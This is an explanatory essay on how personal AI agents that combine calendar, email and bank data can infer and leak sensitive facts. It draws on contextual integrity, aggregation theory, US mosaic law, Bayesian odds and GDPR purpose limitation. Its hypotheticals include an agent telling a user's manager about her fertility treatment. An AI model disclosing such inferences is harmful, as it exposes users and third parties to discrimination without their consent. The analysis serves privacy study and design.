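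The agent's longer message does badly on all three grounds. The manager might approve the change more readily, but Ana would lose the choice of whom to tell and might worry about her next promotion. An employer who learns this way that an employee is planning a pregnancy can treat her unfairly without mentioning the pregnancy. To arrange work, the manager needs to know only when Ana is free. If patients learned that their agents were telling employers about their treatment, some would pay the clinic in cash or keep appointments out of their calendars.

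Other new flows would be acceptable under contextual integrity. Suppose an agent notices that a herbal remedy in Ana's shopping receipts interacts badly with a drug in her health app, and offers to tell her pharmacist. Shops don't normally report purchases to pharmacists, so the flow departs from custom. But it protects her health, which is the purpose of the pharmacist's role, and she can decline. A rule that kept shopping data and health data apart would block this flow.

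### A norm in temporal logic

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) expresses norms of this kind in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at some later time" to ordinary logic. In their model, people and organisations have roles and send each other messages, and each message adds to what its recipient knows. A program can then check a record of these events against the norms.

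DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, give the general form of the check, which is essentially:

□ ∀p₁, p₂, m: send(p₁, p₂, m) → (φ₁⁺ ∨ φ₂⁺ ∨ …) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ φ₂⁻ ∧ …)

The box means "at every moment". Whenever p₁ sends p₂ a message m, the message must satisfy at least one positive norm (φ⁺) and every negative norm (φ⁻). A positive norm gives permission. For example, a hospital may send health information *if* the recipient will keep it confidential. A negative norm sets a requirement, such as that the hospital may send the information *only if* the recipient will do so. A message is forbidden if no positive norm applies to it, but a negative norm does not affect messages outside its subject matter.

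One negative norm comes from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US law on financial privacy. In simplified form, it is:

inrole(p₁, institution) ∧ inrole(p₂, non-affiliate) ∧ inrole(q, consumer) ∧ t ∈ npi → ◆send(p₁, q, notice) ∨ ◇send(p₁, q, notice)

"npi" stands for non-public personal information, ◆ means "at some earlier time" and ◇ means "at some later time". The formula means that if a financial institution gives a company outside its group non-public personal information about a consumer, the institution must notify the consumer beforehand or afterwards. The conditions to the left of the arrow specify the sender, recipient, subject and information type, and the transmission principle is on the right.

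Ana's case needs a norm about consent. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, use a predicate for a person's earlier consent to a particular transmission, and with it one could write:

inrole(p₁, assistant-of(q)) ∧ inrole(p₂, employer-of(q)) ∧ t ∈ health → ◆consents(q, send(p₁, p₂, (q, t)))

An assistant may give an employer health information about a person only if that person has already consented to that assistant telling that employer. When Ana accepted her bank's scopes, she consented to her bank sending payment records to the agent's provider. That consent does not satisfy this rule because the sender, recipient and type of information are all different.

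Someone applying a norm written this way still has to judge why information was sent and what kind of information it is. DeYoung and colleagues found that the 2006 logic took no account of a disclosure's purpose, and they had to add it before they could formalise large parts of two US privacy laws. But a log of messages rarely shows why someone sent them, so Datta and colleagues let a condition be true, false or unknown, and leave questions of purpose to human auditors. The information must also be labelled correctly. A program that labels the clinic's street address as a location would never apply the norm about health, and Ana's agent has reason to label the address as health information only after comparing it with her payments.

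The 2006 model can represent that comparison. As Radics (2009) outlines in *Privacy in Context*, it includes computation rules and a record of what each party knows. With a suitable rule, a party that knows Ana's Thursday address and her payments can work out that she is a patient. But the general formula restricts only the sending of messages, so its norms can't forbid the agent from making this inference if it tells nobody.

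### When only Ana sees the result

Suppose the agent matches the address with the payments, tells Ana that treatment will probably take up her Thursdays until March, and sends nothing to anyone else. Nissenbaum uses "flow" to mean information passing from one party to another, so information has flowed only if the agent counts as a party separate from Ana.

One view is that the agent is an extension of Ana, like a spreadsheet. She may look at her calendar and bank statement side by side, and adding up her payments in a spreadsheet discloses nothing. If the agent's reading is simply her reading, it discloses nothing either. Combining data privately can even protect privacy. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) proposes privacy controls that centre on a person instead of on each app, and predicts that agents will make them feasible because agents can work across contexts and remember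 a user's preferences. An agent that hadn't worked out what kind of place Ana's Thursday address was might paste it into a message to the manager. It could also avoid that mistake by leaving out everything the manager doesn't need, so combining data can help an agent be discreet but isn't required for it.

The opposing view is that the agent and its provider together are a new recipient, because the agent, unlike a spreadsheet on Ana's laptop, has a company behind it with plans for her data. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarises a June 2026 panel on which Nissenbaum and others discussed agents. Participants worried that the word "agent" obscures who is acting and where the data goes, hides the company's control, and encourages users to overestimate their own.

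Nissenbaum answers a possible defense of the extension view, that the provider gained nothing new by combining records it already had. Her example is Facebook's ability to infer that a user is gay from their network of friends. If the norms let Facebook have this information only when the user posts it, she argues, being able to infer it does not remove the prohibition. One has to judge the flow of the inferred fact separately, using all five parameters. She doesn't claim that an inference always inherits the strictest norms, or that the norms for the original data carry over to it. In Ana's case, the provider would have gone from holding an address and some payments to holding a medical fact that she never gave it.

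Whether the provider counts as a recipient should depend on what it can do with the result. If the model runs on Ana's laptop and the provider keeps nothing, the extension view is right, because only Ana can learn or use the inference. If the model runs on the provider's computers but they delete the text immediately and no employee can read it, the provider is more like a postal service carrying a sealed letter. The provider becomes a recipient when it stores the inference for later use, lets staff review it or trains a model on it. Google and OpenAI may both do some of this, so their users can't assume that a conclusion shown only to them stays private.

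The extension view also works less well when the information is about someone else. An agent could compare a colleague's calendar gaps with his messages and tell Ana that he is probably interviewing for another job. Ana could see both sources and might have noticed this herself, but the colleague shared his calendar to arrange meetings. He has good reason to object to software that searches it for signs of disloyalty, even if Ana never repeats what she learns.

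Nissenbaum's theory could cover more private combinations if it had a parameter for use. Anupam Datta, one of her co-authors on the formal model, has urged her to add one, and she writes that she is "increasingly persuaded". One reason is that a company can get data by buying the firm that holds it, even where norms would forbid that firm to pass the data on. *CA-CI* (Roemmich, Martin and Schaub, 2026) adds purpose as a sixth parameter. Its example is Foodinho, a delivery company whose customers rate their deliveries. A rating may help to evaluate the service, or it may go into a hidden profile that Foodinho uses to evaluate the courier as a worker. A provider could likewise compare Ana's Thursdays with her payments to find her a free day, or to decide whether to show her advertisements for prams. Data-protection law also restricts purposes, but it starts from those a company has stated,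 whereas contextual integrity starts from those of the social setting.

If the provider keeps nothing and uses the inference only for Ana's task, the inference itself is not a violation under the five-parameter theory. Ana may still be upset that software worked out something she hadn't told it. Nissenbaum (2007) presented contextual integrity as a way to evaluate flows of information, not as a full definition of privacy, so she left room for complaints that don't involve a flow.

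### What people find appropriate

Researchers can look for norms by asking people which flows they would accept. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 80 older adults who spent three days with a voice assistant that supported their health and wellbeing to rate their comfort with the use or sharing of seven types of data on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants were most comfortable with the assistant using the data to personalise its support (5.50 on average), followed by sharing through the assistant with clinicians (5.28) and with care partners such as relatives (5.05). Comfort also varied by type of data, averaging 5.89 for demographic information and 4.59 for reminiscences, and comfort with a given type depended partly on who would use or receive it.

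These results somewhat support the idea that people regard an agent's own use of their data as less of a disclosure than telling another person. But the differences were small, and participants rated sharing with people on the second day and the assistant's use on the third, so growing familiarity may explain part of the gap. The volunteers were also unusually comfortable with technology. Viranda and colleagues caution that the ratings don't show greater trust in AI, and recommend separate permissions for use by the assistant and for sharing.

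People may find an inference more acceptable if it concerns the present. In a study that Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider summarise, Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi surveyed 598 people about AI-generated information that might go to advertisers, government agencies, technology firms or medical teams. Participants judged it more appropriate to share inferences about the near term than predictions about the distant future, particularly when the information concerned identity or major life events. An agent that infers Ana's current treatment might therefore trouble people less than one that predicts she will take parental leave next year. The survey described uses in the public interest, so its results are weak evidence of how people would judge a company that used the same predictions for profit.

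People may also accept a flow because they trust an institution or have no alternative. In the same volume, Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty report interviews with nineteen high school students about educational software. Most were comfortable with schools collecting academic data, and they objected more to classmates seeing it than to parents or teachers seeing it. About half were uneasy about software that tracked their devices or behaviour. But students tended to assume that anything their school had adopted was safe, and they usually had to use it. An employee whose company installs an agent in the work chat may be in a similar position.

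Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) observe in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* that quantitative studies in human-computer interaction identify appropriate information flows, the first stage of Nissenbaum's method, but rarely evaluate them. A majority's comfort with a flow is evidence of a norm, but it doesn't show that the norm treats everyone fairly.

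### Missing, unfair and disputed norms

Few scholars have rejected the theory outright. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, itself critical, found no dissenters among the scientists who discuss the theory. But people who work with it have raised serious difficulties, and agents make several of them worse.

The most obvious difficulty is that personal AI agents are too new to have settled norms. Nissenbaum concedes that for some technologies it may be impossible to find an established norm to compare with the new flow, but she says one can still set out the five parameters and go straight to interests, values and purposes. This is slower and leaves more room for disagreement, though other theories that rely on social norms have the same problem. The problem is smaller for Ana's message, because the norms about telling an employer about an illness are old and still apply when software writes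 the message. Only the norms about what the agent's provider may learn and keep are unsettled.

An organisation can shape people's expectations until a questionable data flow appears normal, a tactic that Noah Apthorpe, a computer scientist at Colgate University, calls "context gaming". If most assistants combine calendars with bank records by default, users may come to expect it, and providers could then cite that expectation as a norm. Apthorpe suggests also asking whether the data are necessary for the stated purpose. An agent doesn't need bank records to move a meeting, even if reading them becomes common.

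Critics have also objected that the theory favours custom. Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt because she thinks they often reflect a compromise among many interests. She accepts that some survive because they suit the powerful, and relies on the second stage to expose them. Suppose managers at Ana's firm have always asked women whether they plan to have children. An agent that followed local custom would answer. Nissenbaum's full method would reject the custom because it exposes women to unfair treatment without helping the firm's work. An agent that learned norms only by observing what people usually send each other would miss that the custom is unfair.

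The second stage can also leave a conflict unresolved. Several speakers at a 2025 meeting on the theory argued that it pays too little attention to power (*The 7th PrivaCI report*, edited by Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025). Roemmich, Schaub and Martin discussed information flows that serve a context's purposes but harm the dignity of vulnerable people. They proposed a minimum standard based on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, which lists what a person needs for a dignified life, including bodily health and affiliation with others. A gain in one capability could not excuse pushing another below its minimum. Under this standard, the benefits of a workplace health programme could not justify using employees' medical data in ways that isolated them from colleagues. People would still have to agree on where the minimum lies.

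Individual differences are harder for an agent to handle. *PrivacySIM* reports that in Wu and colleagues' survey about an imaginary assistant, few combinations of data and app received the same answer from everyone. An employee who tells the whole office about her treatment and one who tells nobody can both be following the same norm, because the norm about health at work largely leaves the choice to the patient. This answers the objection that a theory of shared norms must ignore individual preferences. But an agent can know the norm perfectly and still not know whether Ana wants her manager to hear about the clinic.

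Nissenbaum treats consent as only one transmission principle among many. A norm can make it necessary, sufficient, both or neither. A doctor may have to report an infection without the patient's consent. Ana's consent is normally enough for her agent to tell her manager about her own treatment, but not for it to reveal what a colleague told her in confidence. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, Nissenbaum (2011) also argues that norms should limit what websites may collect and share, however clear their notices are.

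Someone who values autonomy may answer that Ana, as an adult, should be free to permit unusual uses of her own data. The theory can accommodate this for many flows by making her consent the transmission principle, but she needs to know which flow she is permitting. Nissenbaum reports that in two large vignette studies she ran with Kirsten Martin, people interpreted a practice differently when its description left out some of the five parameters. The question "May I use your bank data?" specifies the subject and a broad type of information but not the recipient or the conditions, so Ana could say yes while thinking of a monthly budget.

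## What a combination reveals that its parts do not

Even if Ana's agent tells nobody about her treatment, it has worked out something she never told it. *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (Solove, 2006) lists aggregation, which means combining pieces of data about a person, among the activities that cause privacy problems. It classes aggregation as a form of information processing, separate from collecting information, disseminating it and intruding on people directly. As Solove explains in a later summary, aggregation can reveal facts that the person "did not expect to be known when providing the data".

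On this view, a privacy problem can arise before anyone discloses anything. Solove also separates aggregation from secondary use, which is using data for a new purpose without the person's consent. An agent that adds up a year of Ana's payments to make the budget she asked for uses them as she intended, but it may still discover her treatment.

People tend to judge their data one item at a time, so they can miss what the items reveal together. In *“I’ve Got Nothing to Hide” and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy*, Solove (2007) imagines someone whose phone records show calls to her parents, a friend in Canada, a video store and a pizza place. She would gladly tell anyone who asked about these calls, and she may be right that no single one is worth hiding. But a year of the same records could also show that she began calling a divorce lawyer in the week she stopped calling her husband.

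### The aggregation problem in databases

Designers of military databases were working on this problem decades ago. *NCSC Technical Report*, a guide by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, defines aggregation as the case where a collection of records needs a higher classification than any record in it. Information can then leak without anyone breaking through a security mechanism, even though every user sees only what they are allowed to see.

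Sometimes the link between two different items is the sensitive part, which the guide calls data association. A company may let everyone see its employees' names and the salaries it pays, but not which employee earns which salary. In cardinal aggregation, the items are all of one type, and the sensitivity comes from their number. An intelligence agency may classify its phone book as a whole but not the individual entries. Both apply to Ana's records. The clinic's address is more sensitive when combined with the payments, and twelve Thursday appointments suggest a course of treatment, which a single appointment would not.

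A database designer can protect a data association, such as the link between name and salary, by labelling it and withholding it from users without clearance. Ashby and colleagues know of no comparably effective way to enforce a rule about quantity, and some researchers consider such rules unsound. The phone-book rule might protect the size of the staff, the names of certain employees or their skills, and it is hard to say which. The agency leaves single entries open because its staff have to phone each other.

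Labelling links is harder for a connected agent, because the calendar company and the bank cannot see each other's records. Ashby and colleagues point out that real adversaries use common knowledge and common sense as well as the data, whereas many database researchers assumed that a snooper would reason only from what was in the database. A language model has plenty of common knowledge and common sense, including some idea of what a fertility clinic does and how often its patients attend.

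### The mosaic theory in US law

American judges have argued about aggregation in cases on police surveillance. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. According to *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012), courts traditionally examined an investigation step by step and found a search only if at least one step was a search by itself. In *United States v. Maynard*, a federal appeals court instead considered 28 days of GPS tracking as a whole and found that it was a search. Kerr named this approach the mosaic theory, after pictures made of tiles that each show little. The court's example, quoted in *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), is close to Ana's case. An observer learns little about a woman from one trip to a gynaecologist, but more if she visits a baby shop a few weeks later.

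Judge Sentelle disagreed with his colleagues, arguing that nobody can expect privacy in their movements on a highway. Lawfare quotes his conclusion: "The sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero." This is coherent as a claim about legal rights, since a court could accept that the whole reveals more than its parts and still find that the law protects none of it. But it is false as a claim about information. Neither a list of names nor a list of salaries shows who earns what, but matching the two lists does.

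Kerr objected on more practical grounds that courts would have to decide how long surveillance must last before it becomes a search, which methods count towards the total, and whether to add together the work of different officers. He preferred that courts rule that certain steps are always searches. *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* tentatively drew the line at about a week, because a person's location today is a good predictor of their location exactly one week later. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court found that seven days of phone-location records, taken together, were protected. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* describes the resulting confusion about the theory's status.

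The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) made the amount of location data police collect less important. Police looking for a bank robber had obtained about two hours of a man's location history from Google, and the Court held that obtaining even this much was a search. The law firm Stevens & Lee, in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, thinks the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice, because courts need not decide how much location data is too much if obtaining even a little is a search.

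The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it does not govern Ana's agent. A rule that protects even a single item of a given type of data also suits police, who can apply for a warrant, better than it suits an assistant. If every clinic payment were off limits, the agent could not produce an accurate budget. Ana wants it to read both sources and be careful about how it connects them.

*Chatrie* offers some support for reading a user's acceptance of one service narrowly, although the recipient of the data in that case was the police. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with Google. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the majority answered that Google's prompts did not describe in detail how much it would collect, and could warn users that their phones would not "work correctly" without the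 feature. Chatrie did not give up his constitutional protection against the police by accepting an app's terms in order to use a phone.

### Ana's case in numbers

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Let H be the hypothesis that Ana is having fertility treatment, C her Thursday calendar entry and B her payments to the clinic. In terms of odds, the theorem gives:

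P(H | C, B) / P(¬H | C, B) = [P(H) / P(¬H)] × [P(C | H) / P(C | ¬H)] × [P(B | H, C) / P(B | ¬H, C)]

The first bracket on the right gives the odds of H before the agent has seen either source. Each of the other two is a likelihood ratio, which compares how common the evidence is when H is true with how common it is when H is false.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the street address belongs to a large building with a fertility clinic among its tenants, and that 1,000 of every 100,000 people like Ana are in treatment, a prior probability of 1%. Of the people in treatment, 40% have a weekly appointment at such a building in their calendars, and 80% have payments to a fertility clinic in their bank records. Among everyone else, 1% have such an appointment, perhaps with a physiotherapist upstairs, and 0.8% make such payments, perhaps to store eggs they froze years ago or to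 help a sister.

| Evidence the agent has seen | Matching people in treatment | Matching people not in treatment | Probability of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither source | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Calendar entry alone | 400 | 990 | 29% |
| Payments alone | 800 | 792 | 50% |
| Both, assuming independence | 320 | 8 | 98% |

The calendar entry alone leaves treatment less likely than not, and the payments alone make it about as likely as not. Together they make it nearly certain, because likelihood ratios multiply. The odds of treatment start at 1 to 99. The calendar entry has a likelihood ratio of 40 and the payments have a ratio of 100, so together they multiply the odds by 4,000, to about 40 to 1.

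The 98% assumes that the two sources are independent within each group, meaning that people who have the appointment are as likely as the rest to make the payments. This is doubtful for people not in treatment. Suppose the clinic also treats hormone disorders, and a fifth of the 792 people who pay it for other reasons go there every week. Then 158 of them match both sources instead of 8. If the figure for people in treatment stays at 320, the probability falls to 67%, and an agent that stated the treatment as a fact would be wrong for one in three of the people who match both sources.

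Dependence can also make the conclusion stronger. If nearly all the other payers are storing eggs and only one in a thousand of them visits the building weekly, the probability rises above 99%. Assuming independence overstates the probability when one innocent cause, such as a hormone disorder, would explain both pieces of evidence.

A language model normally doesn't calculate how likely its guess is to be right before it writes a sentence, and "Ana's fertility treatment" reads the same whether that chance is 67% or 98%. If the guess is wrong, Ana may still lose a promotion because her manager believes she is planning a pregnancy. Solove lists spreading false or misleading information as a separate problem, distortion, and a careless combination can cause both.

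Ashby and colleagues describe a "probabilistic inference channel", which exists when the chance of an unauthorised inference is above an acceptable limit. With a limit of 60%, Ana's calendar and bank records would each pass, but the two combined would fail, even at the lower figure of 67%. A program that tested each service separately would therefore miss the problem.

### Harm from a chain of lawful steps

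KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, apply similar reasoning to whole sequences of events. They call a privacy harm compositional if it meets three conditions:

1. Each step is lawful on its own.
2. Each step is necessary, so that removing or changing any one of them would have prevented the harm.
3. The chain as a whole carries information out of the setting where the person shared it, against that setting's norms or a law protecting the information, and this has a real effect on the person.

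They contrast this with cumulative risk. Two systems with weak security are more dangerous than one, but an inspector who examined either could find its weakness and fix it. In a compositional case, the inspector would examine each step and correctly find nothing unlawful.

The paper's main example is X, a cancer survivor in a country where the law lets survivors leave a past diagnosis out of insurance applications. X turns on a chatbot's memory and tells it about a fear that the cancer will return. Later, X asks the chatbot for help with an insurance questionnaire. It drafts answers that don't mention cancer but do mention regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. X submits them, and the insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, rates X as a higher risk. According to the paper, nobody broke the law that was meant to prevent this outcome.

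KC and colleagues argue that the usual reviews would miss the problem. The chatbot company checks whether its store of memories is secure, and the insurer checks whether its software is accurate and unbiased. If X challenged the decision, it would be traced to words that X had submitted.

It is less clear whether each step was also blameless. X did nothing wrong by confiding in the chatbot. KC and colleagues concede that the insurer may have broken the law without knowing it if the protection extends to indirect signs of the diagnosis. The drafting step is the hardest to call blameless. KC and colleagues answer one objection to it by arguing that using saved notes fits the chatbot's declared purpose of "personalised assistance". But in an appendix they criticise memory systems that retrieve notes only because their meaning is relevant, regardless of the context in which the user shared them.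 If that is a fault, the company committed it at the drafting step, and a reviewer could have found it there.

A good human adviser would have known about the survivors' law, or at least asked X before putting hospital visits on an insurance form. If the form asked directly about recent hospital appointments and the law did not cover them, leaving them out could have been dishonest. But if it asked an open question about X's career, the chatbot included, unprompted, a hint about the cancer that X had a right to withhold. X could have deleted the hint, but the draft never mentioned cancer, so it would have looked safe to someone who didn't know how underwriting software treats references to hospital visits.

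The paper's everyday example has the same gap. Someone confides in a friend, the friend mentions it at dinner, and a guest repeats it to the person's employer. The friend may have done nothing illegal but has still betrayed a confidence. KC and colleagues have shown how harm can occur when each step passes a legal check, but not that it can occur when no one is at fault.

The message that tells Ana's manager about the clinic is easier to catch than the cases KC and colleagues consider hard, in which no company holds all the pieces at one time. Ana's provider had all the pieces when the agent wrote the draft, and anyone who read the draft and knew who would receive it could see what was wrong.

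A disclosure spread over two messages would be harder to catch. Suppose the agent tells the manager only that Ana is busy on Thursdays until March. A week later, at her request, it asks the personnel department whether the company's health insurance covers fertility treatment. Each message contains no more than its recipient needs, but if the manager and the personnel officer talk, they can work out why Ana is busy on Thursdays. To foresee this, the agent would need a record of what it had already told people and some idea of who talks to whom.

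*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, uses the term "composition" for a disclosure that emerges only when someone combines two or more responses. The survey finds that controls on single steps are less effective against composition than against any other kind of privacy failure. Giving each service its own agent doesn't solve the problem either. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tested groups of agents whose answers were harmless individually but could together expose someone's health or identity. In the agents' worst result, adversaries who pooled the answers succeeded 70% of the time when the agents' only protection was ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

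### People who never agreed to anything

Ana's inbox and bank records contain information about other people. Suppose her brother emails that he has sold his car, her bank records show three transfers to him since spring, and her calendar has an entry for driving him to a court building. An agent that combines these to prepare her for a family dinner could infer that he is in serious debt. He told Ana about the car and knew about the transfers, but he did not choose to tell a technology company that he might be insolvent. Ana cannot consent on his behalf, just as an employee who connects a shared workspace cannot consent for colleagues.

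Ana cannot always protect herself by refusing. If she disconnects her bank but her partner's agent reads a calendar that lists "clinic with Ana" every Thursday, the partner's provider can make the same inference without any of Ana's accounts. Phone-location records can also reveal information about other people. Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*, notes that they can show which friends' phones are moving alongside one's own. In *Chatrie*, the police started with every phone Google had recorded within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery and ended with three names, and prosecutors charged one of those people.

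Requiring everyone's permission would be unreasonable. An assistant couldn't sort an inbox if each correspondent had to agree first, and people have always drawn conclusions from what their relatives tell them. Ana's brother would probably expect his sister to notice that he is in trouble. He has less reason to expect a company to store that conclusion, or an agent to mention it when Ana asks for help writing to their parents. The agent can help Ana with her own affairs without keeping a file on him or repeating what it inferred about him.

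### When combining data protects the user

Solove does not think that any activity in his taxonomy, including aggregation, is bad in itself. In a debate with María Angel and Ryan Calo, Solove (2026) defends the taxonomy as more flexible than a definition of privacy's essence. An activity's inclusion means that it needs to be weighed, and the result can favour combining the data.

Suppose a fraudster sends Ana an invoice that appears to come from her fertility clinic but gives a new account number. The email looks ordinary, and her bank would let her pay it. An agent that compares the invoice with her earlier payments can notice the change and tell her to phone the clinic. This requires connecting her email with the payments she would least like her manager to know about. Similarly, an agent needs both her shopping receipts and her health app to warn her that a herbal remedy interacts badly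 with her medicine. Both warnings help Ana, so learning something new about a person is not in itself a harm.

Richard Posner, an American judge, went further in defending government surveillance. In a passage that Solove quotes, he argued that machine processing cannot by itself invade privacy, because a computer is not sentient and its sifting keeps most of the data from human readers. His argument applies fairly well to the invoice. The agent can compare hundreds of payments without anyone reading them, whereas a human bookkeeper would soon learn about Ana's treatment.

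But Posner was describing an initial sift of data, and an agent goes on to write messages, save notes and act. His argument covers comparing the invoice with the payments, but not a note about fertility treatment that the provider keeps afterwards and its staff may read. Posner also suspected that people who complain about lost privacy mostly want to conceal facts that others might use against them, as Ana does, with good reason.

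The agent can warn Ana about the fraud without telling anyone else what it knows. If she asks it to report the invoice, the bank needs the fraudster's account number and the date of the email, but not her Thursday appointments.

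## Purpose limitation and consent in data-protection law

Data-protection law applies when Ana's agent compares her calendar with her bank records, even if it tells nobody what it finds. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the "processing" of personal data, and the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines processing to include "aligning or combining" data. Under the GDPR, a private inference is therefore ordinary processing that somebody has to justify, even though it is hard to fit into the five parameters of contextual integrity.

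The controller, which is the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must meet two separate requirements. First, it needs a legal basis for each use. Article 6 lists six, and three matter most for agents: the person's consent, necessity for a contract with that person, and the controller's legitimate interests, unless the person's own interests outweigh them. Second, it must follow the principle of purpose limitation. Under Article 5(1)(b), it must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process the data further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes.

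Hong Kong similarly prohibits using personal data for an unrelated new purpose without express consent, and its privacy regulator, the PCPD, recently applied this rule to domestic workers. The PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases* (2026) describes three workers who gave lenders their employers' names, home addresses and phone numbers when they applied for loans. People who work in a household can hardly avoid knowing such details, but the regulator still found that each worker had broken the rule and sent them warning letters. On the same day, it published guidance on agentic AI.

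### Whether a new purpose is compatible

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors that a controller must consider when it wants to use data for a new purpose without consent or a law that authorises the change. For example, Ana's provider may have obtained her bank records to help her track her spending, and the agent could now use them to arrange a meeting at work.

The first factor is any link between the old purpose and the new one. In the *Digi* case (2022), a Hungarian internet company copied customers' data into a test database to repair a fault. The EU's Court of Justice looked for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link, and accepted that fixing errors could be compatible with serving the customers. Keeping the database long after the repair broke a separate rule on how long data may be stored. Tracking Ana's spending is closely linked to checking a suspicious invoice against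 her earlier payments, since both help her pay the right people the right amounts, but it has almost nothing to do with moving her meeting.

The controller must also consider the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the person. This helps the provider a little, because Ana connected her bank to an assistant, and people expect assistants to help with more than one kind of task. But a user who connects a bank account to make a budget would be very surprised to find information from it in a message to her manager.

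The nature of the data counts against the provider. Article 6(4) singles out health data, and payments to a fertility clinic reveal something about Ana's health. A record of her grocery shopping would usually raise less concern.

The next factor is the possible consequences for the person. If the agent tells the manager about the clinic, Ana may lose a promotion. If the agent uses the payments only to work out that she should ask for Fridays until March, and the company does not keep the inference, the worst likely consequence is that she feels spied on. The invoice check could save her money.

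The last factor is whether there are safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. A provider could strengthen its case for the private inference by deleting it when the task ends and blocking health information from outgoing messages. Encryption would not protect Ana from the longer message, because the danger comes from the person meant to read it.

These factors require an overall judgement. The invoice check passes easily, and the message about the clinic fails. It is doubtful that the private inference passes, mainly because the agent could move the meeting without it.

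A stricter rule also applies to bank data in the EU. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a firm that reads a customer's payment accounts to give them an overview of their money may use the data only for the service the customer explicitly requested. If Ana's provider, or a firm working for it, reads her account under the directive to track her spending, it would need her consent or a specific legal provision before using the data to arrange meetings, even if the five factors weighed in favor of that use.

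### Whether "help me with my tasks" is a purpose

A provider could try to avoid the compatibility test by choosing a broad purpose at the start. If it collected Ana's bank records to "help with her tasks", using them to move a meeting would not be a new purpose.

In a 2013 opinion on purpose limitation, a joint working party of European regulators gave "improving users' experience" and "marketing purposes" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague. A purpose such as "help me with my tasks" has the same defect, because a user cannot tell which uses of her bank records it rules out.

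Ana's requests are much more specific than the provider's slogan. "Move my Thursday meeting" identifies a purpose well enough for anyone to judge which data it needs. A provider could therefore define its purpose as carrying out users' requests with the data each request requires. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, leans toward this approach in a January 2026 report on agents. As quoted in NAVEX's *ICO report agentic AI opportunities and risks*, the ICO wants organisations to have "a clear purpose" for the information an agent uses, and recommends specifying one for each stage of development and use. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, adds that using an agent "is not a purpose in itself".

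The provider may not need to rely on consent for a task that Ana requests. She has a contract with it for an assistant, and the GDPR permits processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. If she asks the assistant to move a meeting, this basis covers reading her calendar but not her bank records, which the task does not require.

A separate principle, data minimisation, limits how much the agent may read even for a proper purpose. AEPD gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list, including everyone else's details, or ask the organiser about that one person. AEPD notes that the choice is the same whether a clerk or an agent does the work. For Ana's meeting, the agent could similarly request only the hours when she is free.

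Defining purposes by the user's requests leaves out whatever the agent does on its own initiative. When a dot searches old purchases for a possible refund, the user has not made a request that specifies the purpose. A general promise to be helpful would not be specific enough, so the provider has to describe the feature plainly enough for users to understand what it will look through, and find a legal basis for it.

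### What makes consent valid

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative act. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a website had not obtained consent by showing users a pre-ticked box.

Informed consent requires Ana to know at least who the controller is and what it will use her data for. The OAuth screen she saw when she connected her calendar was not enough, because the calendar company did not have to tell her why the agent's provider would access her data or what else the provider might combine it with. A provider that relies on consent therefore has to explain its purposes on its own screens, before or alongside the login page.

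Consent must be specific to a purpose, and a controller with several purposes should let people decide on each separately where appropriate. Ana should be able to accept help with her budget and refuse to let the provider train models on her payments. If one button covers both, her consent is presumed not to be freely given under the GDPR's recitals, which guide the regulation's interpretation. Consent is also suspect when a company offers a service only to people who agree to processing that the service doesn't need.

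Ana can withdraw her consent at any time, and doing so must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. But if the agent had saved a note about her clinic payments, the provider could no longer rely on her consent to use it. It would need another legal basis or would have to delete the note if she asked. The provider must also be able to prove that she consented, which is difficult if it kept only a token.

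The AEPD recommends letting people set consent by category of data, kind of processing and recipient, and change it at any time. It also suggests lists of permitted and forbidden uses. Ana could then forbid the agent from sending health information to anyone at her company, without having to foresee a message about a fertility clinic.

An agent that signs up for a news site or books a hotel may be asked for consent and click "Accept". AEPD's guidance warns that an agent could in this way give consents or enter into contracts for its user by mistake or because an attacker tricked it, a problem that older software seldom caused. AEPD thinks there should be some control over this. The problem is legally difficult because consent is supposed to express the wishes of the person whose data are at stake. If Ana told the agent to accept only essential cookies, its click arguably conveys her decision.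 If the agent accepted everything because that was the quickest route to the booking page, it is unclear whose wish the click expressed.

### Health data and guesses about health

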